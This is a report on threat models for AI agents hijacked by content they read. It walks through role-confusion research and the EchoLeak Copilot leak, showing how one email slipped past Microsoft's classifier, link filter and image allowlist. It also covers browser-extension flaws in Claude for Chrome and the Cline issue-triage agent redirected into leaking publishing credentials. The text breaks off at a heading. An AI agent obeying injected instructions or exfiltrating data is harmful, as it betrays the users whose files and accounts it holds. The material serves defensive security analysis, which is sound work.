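# Threat models for AI agents whose behaviour can be altered by the content they process

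## How content can redirect an AI agent, and how this differs from ordinary software failure

A language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly reading information and making tool calls, which are requests for other software to send an email, open a page or run a command, for example. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, web browsers, code repositories and payment systems. Much of what an agent reads comes from people who have no authority over its task. If one of them places an instruction in an email or on a web page, the agent may carry it out and depart from what its user wanted. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking.

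Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, described the problem in June 2026 as architectural and unsolved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). In a joint guide a month earlier, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

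Deciding which tasks are low-risk requires a threat model, a description of what needs protection and from whom, what the attacker can control and know, and what harm could follow. A threat model for an agent starts with how the agent takes in text.

### The agent's loop

Suppose Maria, who runs a small catering firm, uses an assistant with access to her mailbox. She asks it to summarise her new messages and email the summary to her business partner, Tom. The inbox contains a client's new guest count, a confidential draft price list from Tom, and an offer from a vegetable dealer neither of them knows.

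*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks a typical agent's work into six steps. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may fetch reference material from a database, and it may write out reasoning about what to do next. The model then generates a tool call, which specifies a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software executes the call. The result goes back to the model, and the loop begins again.

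For Maria's request, the model would first call for a list of new messages and then for the text of each one. When it writes the summary, it works from a single sequence, called the agent's context, that contains the developer's instructions, Maria's request, Tom's price list and everything the dealer wrote. A conventional program has separate inputs for separate purposes, whereas an agent, as Wang and colleagues point out, holds them all in one memory with markers between the parts.

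The model has to process Maria's request and the dealer's message together to summarise the message in the way she asked. Developers therefore leave both in the sequence and label each as either the user's words or the output of a tool. They train the model to obey the user and to treat tool output as information only.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how closely a model's internal activity matches the role labels on its text, such as "user" or "tool output". They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could only learn the effect of the label. They then applied it to text whose style and label disagreed. In one model, text written in the style of a user scored 99.7% as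 user text under the correct label. Under a tool-output label, it still scored 87.6% as user text and only 9.3% as tool output.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the misperception was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most. The method needs access to a model's internals, so it cannot establish how well the newest closed models distinguish between labels. It does give a concrete reason why a developer's label alone is weak protection, which is that the outsider still controls the style of the labelled text.

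### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" is older than most AI agents. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained a different instruction. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Developers were building products that joined their own instructions to whatever a visitor typed and sent the model the result as one string. Within days, people were getting a recruitment company's Twitter bot to post absurd replies by writing to it.

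Those were direct injections, in which the attacker addresses the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection. They observed that when a model retrieves outside material, an attacker can plant instructions in that material without touching the victim's system. They already listed email as a delivery route, because an attacker can send a message to an inbox without waiting for anyone to search for it. Wang and colleagues add a supply-chain variety, in which the attacker corrupts a reference database or the model's training data.

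If Maria typed a trick instruction into her own assistant, that would be direct injection, and she would mostly be attacking herself. The dealer can't log in to the assistant or talk to it, but he has her email address, which is enough to attempt an indirect injection.

### Three different failures

Suppose the dealer wants to see the firm's prices or, failing that, wants Maria to read his offer first. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces three separate paths from untrusted data to harm.

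One way content can redirect an agent is through what Qu and colleagues call attribution confusion, where the agent mistakes data for a command. For example, the dealer's message asks for a copy of the price list, and the assistant sends it to him even though Maria didn't ask it to. To rule this out, Qu and colleagues require every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user.

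The requirement is hard to apply because users sometimes want the agent to follow instructions in outside content. If Maria writes "do whatever the venue asks for in its email", the venue's requests become legitimate instructions within that scope, and a defence that ignores everything in the email would prevent the agent from doing what she asked. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly omit such tasks, which makes defences that discard outside content look better than they are. They built a benchmark with five kinds of these tasks and tested eight defences, none of which was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

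A data flow violation is harder to notice. The assistant picks the right tool for the right purpose, but an untrusted value ends up in the call. Maria did ask for an email to Tom, but if the assistant looks for his address in the morning's messages, and the dealer has put Tom's name beside an address the dealer controls, the summary may go to the dealer. No one has issued a false command, and a check that only confirmed Maria wanted an email sent would pass it. Preventing this requires a record of where each piece of data came from and what it has influenced (its provenance), and a rule that blocks private data from going to unapproved destinations.

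In judgement manipulation, every tool call can be correct. The dealer fills his message with claims that his offer is the most important item of the day, and the assistant puts it at the top of the summary, above the client's new guest count. Qu and colleagues state the property that fails here in a formula. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the outside data, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision. Let *δ* be an addition to the data that has no bearing on the right answer. The decision is sound if

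*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

for every such *δ*, where ⊕ means adding the material to the data. Maria's summary should rank the messages in the same order with the dealer's boasting as without it.

Fixing attribution confusion would not protect a model's judgement. A model that always knows who wrote which sentence and never obeys the dealer still has to read his message, because Maria wants it in the summary, and judge how much it matters. Software can keep tool names and addresses apart from untrusted text, or check them against a list, because they are discrete items. A judgement of importance has to be based on the untrusted text itself, so removing the text would remove the evidence. For that reason, Qu and colleagues regard judgement as the least developed of the areas they examined, with no technique that offers a guarantee.

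They also answer the objection that the property is too vague to use, arguing that naming the gap is worthwhile because current defences overlook it. The objection still has some force, because the formula presupposes a right answer and an addition is irrelevant only in relation to that answer. A dealer's praise for his own carrots is plainly irrelevant. A claim that the offer expires at noon is relevant if true and manipulative if false, and an assistant cannot tell which from the message alone. Testers can apply the formula to cases whose right answers they already know, but an assistant handling a live inbox does not have those answers.

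### A threat model for the inbox

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. A usable threat model also has to list the assets at stake and the consequences of losing them. The entries for Maria's assistant might look like this.

| Part | What it covers | Maria's inbox |
|---|---|---|
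| Assets | Whatever needs protection | The price list, the other messages, the power to send mail in Maria's name, and a summary she can rely on |
| Position | An outsider who can only supply content, a user with limited rights, or a supplier of the model or its tools | Outsider: the dealer can put text in the inbox but cannot log in |
| Knowledge | Inputs and outputs only, the system's design, or full access to the model | Little: he may guess that the firm uses an assistant, and he sees only mail that reaches him |
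| Goal | Stealing data, altering behaviour, or stopping the service | A copy of the price list, or the top place in the summary |
| Persistence | A single attempt or a sustained campaign | One message, unless he keeps writing or the assistant stores notes for later sessions |
| Consequences | The harm that follows from success | A supplier who knows the firm's prices, a poor purchase, or mail that clients wrongly take to be Maria's |

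The position entry would surprise someone used to protecting ordinary systems, because the dealer has the weakest position available and needs no stolen password. Chu ranks the parties to a deployment by how much authority they should have, with the developer first, then the operator, the user, and finally the environment, meaning everything the agent reads from outside. In Chu's account, most agents implicitly give the environment high trust, which inverts the ranking.

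The entries in a threat model depend on the circumstances. If someone takes over Tom's email account, the hostile text arrives from a trusted address, and a rule that admits only known senders no longer helps. If the assistant keeps long-term notes, Chu's survey places the attack in a different class, because an attacker may plant the text weeks before it causes harm in a separate session, and neither session contains evidence of both events.

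The consequences depend above all on the assistant's tools. An assistant that can only display a summary to Maria could mislead her, but it could not mail the price list to anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate guide cites an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. It calls for strict least privilege, meaning only the access that the current task requires. Willison has since coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Maria's assistant has all three. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Fogel considers the idea only a helpful rule of thumb, since researchers have shown attacks that work with just two of the three.

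### Counting successes

A threat model describes what could happen, and researchers use the attack success rate to describe how often it does. This rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two versions can differ widely for the same agent.

Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction. They made 100 attempts and counted an attempt as a success if the agent uploaded the file. With a standard injection, most of the models they tried uploaded the file 0 to 2% of the time, and one did so 26% of the time.

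An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed at least once if the sender can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 2% success rate per attempt and 100 attempts, this is about 87%. A tester who counted the whole inbox as one scenario, and allowed the sender 100 messages, would therefore record a far higher success rate than one who counted each message separately.

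Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption. A hundred copies of one failed message may all fail for the same reason, and a hundred successes may all exploit the same weakness. Zorz (2026) reported in November, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, that a large set of findings from a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, may be one attack repeated. In the research Zorz covered, training on more attacks even left agents easier to hijack. A success rate therefore means little unless we know how many attempts were made, how varied they were, and whether the attacker could adapt after each failure.

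### Four familiar failures compared

Security teams already have procedures for familiar kinds of failure, and each procedure depends on assumptions about the failure. Maria's firm could face four of these kinds.

An ordinary programming bug can cause errors without an attacker. For example, the mail program might put the wrong date on messages that arrive on 29 February. The same input produces the same error, except when the bug depends on timing. A programmer can correct the code and rerun the input to confirm that this bug is gone, though the test does not rule out other bugs.

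SQL injection can occur when a program builds a query in SQL, a database language, by joining its own command to text a visitor typed. The visitor can then type characters that the database executes. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command. Reviewers can check the code to confirm that each query follows this pattern.

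A confused deputy is a program induced to use its privileges by someone who lacks them. MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example from chip design. Untrusted code cannot read a protected area of the chip, so it has a data-transfer controller fetch the contents, and the controller makes the request under its own identity. The fix is to pass the original requester's identity to the target, which then refuses the request. MITRE rates automated code analysis as highly effective at finding the weakness, because a tool can trace input from where it enters to where it has an effect.

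Maria's assistant resembles that controller because it can open the price list, which the dealer cannot do. The six agencies describe a similar case in the Australian Signals Directorate guide, where an attacker uses an over-privileged procurement agent to get contracts changed and payments approved. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent acts under its own trusted identity. But the standard repair works poorly for Maria's assistant. When it mails the price list, it is unclear who made the request, because Maria's words and the dealer's words both contributed to the tool call. If the assistant runs under Maria's login, it passes on her identity.

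A deceived employee is perhaps the closest match to a redirected agent. A caller with a plausible story persuades a bookkeeper to change a supplier's bank details. The same story may fail with a colleague, or with the same bookkeeper on another day. Employers respond with training and with procedures such as a second signature, and a drill shows how many people were fooled that week. The agencies make the same comparison when they warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider threat. The comparison has limits, because a firm may run many copies of one model, and a message that works once may work across all of them. An attacker with access to the same model can also rehearse in private.

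| Failure | Trigger | Does it repeat reliably? | Repair | Can a test show that it is gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming bug | An input or state the code handles wrongly | Usually | Correct the code | Yes, for that defect |
| SQL injection | Input that the database executes as a command | Yes | Parameterised queries | Largely, by checking how the code builds each query |
| Confused deputy | A request that a privileged program passes on as its own | Yes, in conventional software | Carry the requester's identity through to the target | Largely, by tracing paths through the code |
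| Deceived employee | A plausible story | No | Training, and procedures that limit one person's power | No, a drill only gives a rate |
| Misled AI agent | Text in the context, often in perfectly ordinary language | Not reliably: the outcome varies with wording and surrounding text | No known repair at the root; training lowers the rate and outside controls limit the harm | No, a test can reveal the weakness but not its absence |

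Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for the last cell. A model may resist an injection because it identifies the text as coming from a tool, which would also protect it against new wordings. Or it may have learned to recognise common attacks, in which case a new wording can get through. A fixed set of test messages cannot show which is the case. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with near-perfect benchmark scores failed almost every time against human testers and adaptive attackers, who change the attack after seeing how the target responds. So if an incident team blocks the dealer's exact message and the assistant ignores it on a second run, that is weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

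### The British argument that there may be no cure

In 2022, Willison first proposed copying the remedy for SQL injection in databases, with one input for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no reliable answer to prompt injection. By April 2023, the original post carried a note that the two-input idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the current design of language models.

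*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two misleads experienced security staff. Engineers could remedy SQL injection because database engines handle commands and data differently. A language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token, a small unit of text. Training a model to prefer real instructions, marking the data sections and scanning for attacks all try to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it. Prompt injection may therefore never be remedied as completely as SQL injection.

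David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". System owners should accept that some risk will remain after all the defences are in place, and should reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack through design, operation and monitoring. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. David C also recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults, and David C fears a repeat.

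The argument's cautious wording ("may never") is appropriate. The fact that a model predicts tokens shows that its design includes no boundary, but does not prove that training could never produce a dependable one. The measurements by Ye and colleagues support the pessimistic reading for the models they examined, and Fogel's verdict in June 2026 suggests that nobody had found a general remedy by then. This evidence covers only the methods people have tried, so it does not prove that a remedy is impossible, but it is reason enough to plan for residual risk.

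There is a larger difference between the model and the system around it. The parameterised query works because the database engine enforces it, whatever the visitor types. In an agent, the ordinary software that executes tool calls can play the same role. It can block mail to any address outside Maria's contact list, and nothing the dealer writes will change that if neither he nor the assistant can edit the list. Security engineers call such a rule a deterministic control, because its outcome does not depend on a model's judgement. David C recommends controls of this kind over attempts to keep hostile text away from the model, and designs such as CaMeL build a whole agent around them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026 also tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards inside the model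 or the agent framework, and to confine higher-risk agents to sandboxes, which are closed environments with access only to what the task requires.

Such controls make agents less useful. David C cites a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. Under this rule, Maria's assistant could no longer read the price list or send mail once it had opened the dealer's message, so it would stop halfway through the job she gave it. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, noted that the rule's author conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

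Controls can also fail because of how they are designed. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already contained every command the attack needed, and others in which the agent's output changed the limits of its own sandbox. A contact list protects Maria only if the assistant cannot add to it. Even then, the list restricts only where the summary goes, so the dealer's vegetables could still appear above the client's guest count.

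## EchoLeak: an email that could make an office assistant leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history, and passing whatever looks relevant to a language model, which writes the answer. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending one email. The employee would not have to open the email or click on anything. The leak would happen later, when the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with private files.

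Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft entered it as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE catalogue, a public list of known security flaws, and rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the first repairs to April and the full fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May. Microsoft's advisory and Aim Labs' research came out on 11 June. In the advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft said that it had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers didn't need to do anything, and that nobody had exploited it.

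No customer is known to have been harmed. Microsoft confirmed this to the discoverers, according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page for customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 June. Customers would have struggled to check this themselves. Reddy and Gujral note that a victim would have seen at most a broken image, and the data would have left through one of Microsoft's own services, so the traffic would probably have looked routine in a company's network logs.

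### Where each safeguard failed

Like the vegetable dealer who writes to Maria, the attacker here can send an email but cannot use the assistant. Microsoft had anticipated such an attacker and added several safeguards to stop an outsider's email from causing data to be sent to an outside server. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains for Aim Labs how the email got past each safeguard.

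The first safeguard was a classifier, a program trained to spot injected instructions and stop them before they reached the model. It could work only if such instructions looked different from normal correspondence, but business email is full of requests, and Aim Labs' message read like one addressed to its recipient. Ravia considers such messages inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that there are few good examples of real injections to train a classifier on.

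Copilot could retrieve only what the employee was allowed to read. This rule works for a human reader, who can read a stranger's letter and a confidential file without the letter controlling what they do with the file. Copilot put the email and the file into one context, where the email's text could direct how the model used the file. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to what is, in effect, a confused deputy.

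Copilot also cited the sources of its answers, so an employee might have noticed that one of them was a stranger's email. But the model wrote those citations, and the email could influence what it wrote. In Aim Labs' demonstration, Copilot did not cite the email.

Two more safeguards were meant to stop data from leaving. The first was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, since a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. The filter missed some ways of writing a link, and it missed the same variations in images, which a browser loads without waiting for a click. The second safeguard allowed the browser to load images only from a list of approved addresses. However, one of the Microsoft services on the list would forward a request, including the data it carried, to an outside address.

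EchoLeak combined two of the failures that Qu and colleagues distinguish: attribution confusion when the assistant processed the email, and a data flow violation when it leaked the data. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big".

That explanation fits the classifier and the missing source reference, but not the link filter or the list of approved addresses, whose gaps were ordinary software flaws. A complete link filter would have stopped the leak that Aim Labs demonstrated, whatever the model did. A tighter list of addresses would have stopped the automatic version, though an employee could still have clicked on a link.

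The discoverers gave conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security wrote on its page for customers that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email. If that setting worked as described, it would have stopped the attack at its first step, but it would also have prevented Copilot from helping with mail from clients or suppliers.

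### A severity score for a hosted assistant

Much of the usual process for disclosing and fixing a flaw worked well. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it in about four months, before the public learned of it. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, the fix reached every customer at once, whereas a flaw in installed software can stay open for years on machines that nobody updates.

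A CVE entry normally lists the vulnerable versions of a product so that administrators can check their own. Copilot has no version that a customer can choose or inspect, and the version field in the EchoLeak entry contains a dash. Microsoft wrote that it published the entry to provide further transparency.

Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3, but the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

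| Rating | Microsoft | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Exploitability subscore | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact subscore | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Overall score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

When the scope is unchanged, the overall score is the sum of the two subscores, here 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. When the scope has changed, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08, and 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) is 9.3 after rounding up. Most of the gap comes from the scope rating, since changing that alone would have raised the US database's score to 8.6.

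Scope in CVSS concerns whether a flaw in one component lets an attacker harm something that a different authority protects. This is often clear for a web server or a database, but for an assistant that reads a user's files with the user's own rights, it depends on whether the assistant and the files count as one system or two. Microsoft's answer fits Ravia's account better, because the harm came from the assistant reading files for an outsider who had no right to see them.

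Both sets of ratings also put the attack's complexity at "low", which in CVSS means that an attacker can expect repeatable success. Whether that holds for a language model needs to be measured. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics, but gives no attack success rate. CVSS has no field for one, so the 9.3 score does not measure how often the attack would work.

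The weakness class, which records the type of flaw, raises a similar problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the catalogue entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak as command injection. Microsoft's entry now has a broader class, a failure to neutralise "special elements" in output that another component uses. This class describes how the data got out well, since the filter missed some of the notation for links and the browser then acted on it. But it is a poor description of the email, which contained sentences with no special elements for a programmer to neutralise.

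Automated forecasts can mislead as well. The GCVE page includes a score from a system called EPSS, which estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 EchoLeak's score was 7%, higher than the scores of about 94% of the flaws in the system. Microsoft had closed the route eighteen months earlier, and customers had nothing to install. A company that ranks its repairs by EPSS score would still put EchoLeak near the top of its list.

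Two later Copilot flaws have the same title as EchoLeak, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes one from October 2025, which also has the same score and ratings as EchoLeak. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers the other, and again requires no action from customers. A security team could not tell from titles and scores alone whether Microsoft had fixed three unrelated mistakes or encountered the same weakness three times.

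### Closing the route and curing the model

Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak was fully mitigated applied to one attack route. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping certain links and images from incoming external content, and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Changes like these can stop an email from getting data out in a particular way, but they don't give the model a reliable way to tell an outsider's request from an employee's.

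*Trust No AI*, a survey of prompt injection, describes an attack on Copilot that preceded EchoLeak. In February 2024, a researcher found that a phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Six months later, Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a version that needed no click. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

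On 3 December 2026 the same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attack chains. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes how, in each one, an unopened email could again make Copilot send private data to an outsider. Each chain sent the data out by a different route, and one route bypassed a documented block on outgoing traffic from a sandbox, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real-world attacks that used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made".

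Cato sells protection against such attacks and so has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft's patches confirm that the flaws were real. For a threat model, the most important point is that every chain began with an email whose instructions got past Microsoft's injection defences and changed what the model did. If Microsoft had removed the model's susceptibility to such instructions in 2025, an outsider who could only send an email could not have used the three new ways of getting data out.

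An incident team handling a case like EchoLeak should record the leak route separately from the model's susceptibility to being misled. The team can mark the route as closed once a test shows that data no longer leaves that way. The susceptibility remains a residual risk, so the team also needs limits that hold even when the model is misled.

Reddy and Gujral suggest several defences. One is to mark external text and instruct the model never to follow commands inside it, but the measurements by Ye and colleagues give little reason to rely on this. Access control based on provenance is more promising, because software could then stop an outsider's email and a confidential file from entering the same context. This would make the assistant somewhat less useful, since employees ask questions that need both. Designs such as CaMeL restrict where data can go across the whole agent instead of blocking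 one exit at a time. Gruss also expected a lasting fix to require a fundamental redesign.

Attacks like EchoLeak are harder to investigate when the agent runs on the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. ShadowLeak also let an email make the agent send out private mail. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software may have had no trace of it. When a provider reports that no customer was affected, it may be the only party with the evidence.

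### A click that nobody made

An agent product can have a security flaw outside the model. Claude for Chrome is an extension from the AI company Anthropic that lets its model Claude read pages and act in the user's browser. In July 2026 Manifold Security, a security firm, reported that another extension on the same computer could fake a click to start tasks in Claude for Chrome, including reading the user's Gmail, latest document and calendar. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check this.

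The flaw arose from an earlier repair. In April, the firm LayerX showed that the extension accepted instructions from any script running on Anthropic's website, including scripts added by other extensions. Anthropic responded by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), this changed what could be asked but "not who could ask it".

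The flaw is a failure of authentication, the check on who is making a request. Manifold classed it as indirect prompt injection, a label that fits poorly because the attacker places no instructions in anything Claude reads. Anthropic wrote all nine tasks, and Claude correctly carries out a legitimate task for someone who had no right to request it. Manifold got the same result with three Claude models, and The Hacker News (2026), which examined the extension's code, concluded, "The bug is in the extension, not the model."

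The browser extension's flaw also has an ordinary fix. According to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*, Manifold researcher Ax Sharma believes one more line of code, rejecting any click the browser marks as artificial, would be enough. A tester could then send a fake click and see the extension refuse it, with the same result on any day and with any model, but no such test exists for the weakness behind EchoLeak.

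The severity scores don't reflect this difference. Manifold rated the click flaw 7.7 when Claude has to ask for approval before acting, and 9.6 when the user has turned approval off. The second score is higher than Microsoft's score for EchoLeak. CVSS measures how much damage a flaw could do and how easily, but not whether a repair will last, so a team that wants to know that has to assess it separately.

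Manifold reported the flaw in Claude for Chrome on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because an earlier one already covered the underlying problem. Eight releases later the code had not changed, and on 14 July The Hacker News found no patch, CVE number or advisory. This flaw persisted because Anthropic had not applied a known, easy fix, whereas Copilot's leaks returned even though Microsoft kept patching them. Repeated flaws in a product are therefore weak evidence on their own that a problem can't be fixed.

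Better training of the model would not have helped either. In November, researchers at Forever Security described a related flaw in Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone. *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a browser extension could send Claude messages under the user's identity. In the researchers' test, Claude hesitated over unfamiliar software but went ahead after a second message that appeared to come from the user. The requests for approval appeared on a page that the extension controlled, so the extension could approve them too. Even a model that perfectly distinguished users from outsiders would have obeyed, because the product presented the extension's messages as the user's.

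CVE numbers are also an unreliable guide to how many such flaws exist, and counting them can mislead buyers who are comparing products. In September the same firm showed that one browser extension could take over the AI assistants in five products, again without any real attacks. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) found CVE numbers for only two of them, Google's Chrome (score 8.8) and Microsoft's Edge (4.2). The flaws in Perplexity's Comet, Opera Neon and Anthropic's extension had none, although the researchers considered Comet the worst case.

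## A tampered software release that began with an AI issue-sorting assistant

Researchers discovered EchoLeak and the browser-extension flaws, and nobody has reported a victim of either. At Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding assistant, a similar flaw preceded a real attack. Cline had set up an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. A stranger could redirect the agent by writing a report, and from there reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. On 17 February 2026, somebody used one of those credentials to release a tampered version of Cline's command-line program.

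Cline keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue", a public bug report or request. GitHub also runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a project. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the company added a workflow on 21 December 2025 that passed each new issue to Anthropic's model Claude for a first analysis. The workflow copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt and let Claude run shell commands, which can start any program on the machine. If a title contained instructions, Claude could carry them out.

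### From the first report to the withdrawal

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December, reported it privately on New Year's Day, and published it in *Clinejection* after more than five weeks without a proper answer. For *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) investigated the incident by searching public archives of GitHub activity with the help of an AI tool. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) describes how the security firm StepSecurity spotted the tampered release.

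| Date (UTC for exact times) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting workflow | Cline |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub and by email | Khan |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan sends three more messages and gets only a ticket number | Khan |
| 28 January, 03:51 | An unknown account opens an issue with a hostile title in Cline's project, and closes it about five minutes later | Bargury |
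| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; within 30 minutes Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing credentials | Cline |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials; Khan forwards this to Cline | Khan |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every old credential | Khan |
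| 17 February, 11:26 | Somebody publishes the tampered version, 2.3.0 | Cline |
| 17 February, 11:40 | StepSecurity's monitoring flags it | Likhith |
| 17 February, 19:23 to 19:30 | Cline publishes a clean version, marks 2.3.0 as deprecated and revokes the right credential | Cline |

Cline left the private report unaddressed for 39 days and acted on the public one in half an hour. It later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

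The attack had probably already leaked by the time Khan published. Khan had tested it on a public copy of Cline's project. Bargury found that anyone could have read the test issues from 2 January, and that the hostile title of 28 January closely resembled them. The test was a few sentences of English that anyone could paste into a new issue, whereas with many software flaws, someone who sees a test still has to work out how to turn it into an attack. Researchers who test agents therefore need to keep even their test messages private.

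### What the release did

Cline distributes its command-line program through npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. The company compared version 2.3.0 with the previous release file by file. Apart from the version number, the only change was a script that ran during installation and added OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer.

Likhith puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. Nobody has published a count of the people affected. That number may be lower, because automated build systems also download packages and a developer may install the same version more than once. The download figure fits the program's normal traffic. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours.

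Investigators disagreed about how dangerous the release was. Likhith considers OpenClaw a valuable tool for an attacker because it can run commands, read files and keep a background service running after a restart. Plate found that the tampered release neither installed nor started that service, and thought the attack was closer to a prank. Cline found no sign that any user data had been taken. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, lists the severity as "low", but Bargury thinks it could hardly be higher.

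The low rating is reasonable if judged by what the added script did, and Bargury's is reasonable if judged by what the stolen credential allowed. Its holder could have published any code and had it run on developers' machines, with access to their source code and passwords. A company deciding how much to spend on protecting its build system should plan for that worse case.

### The credential that Cline missed

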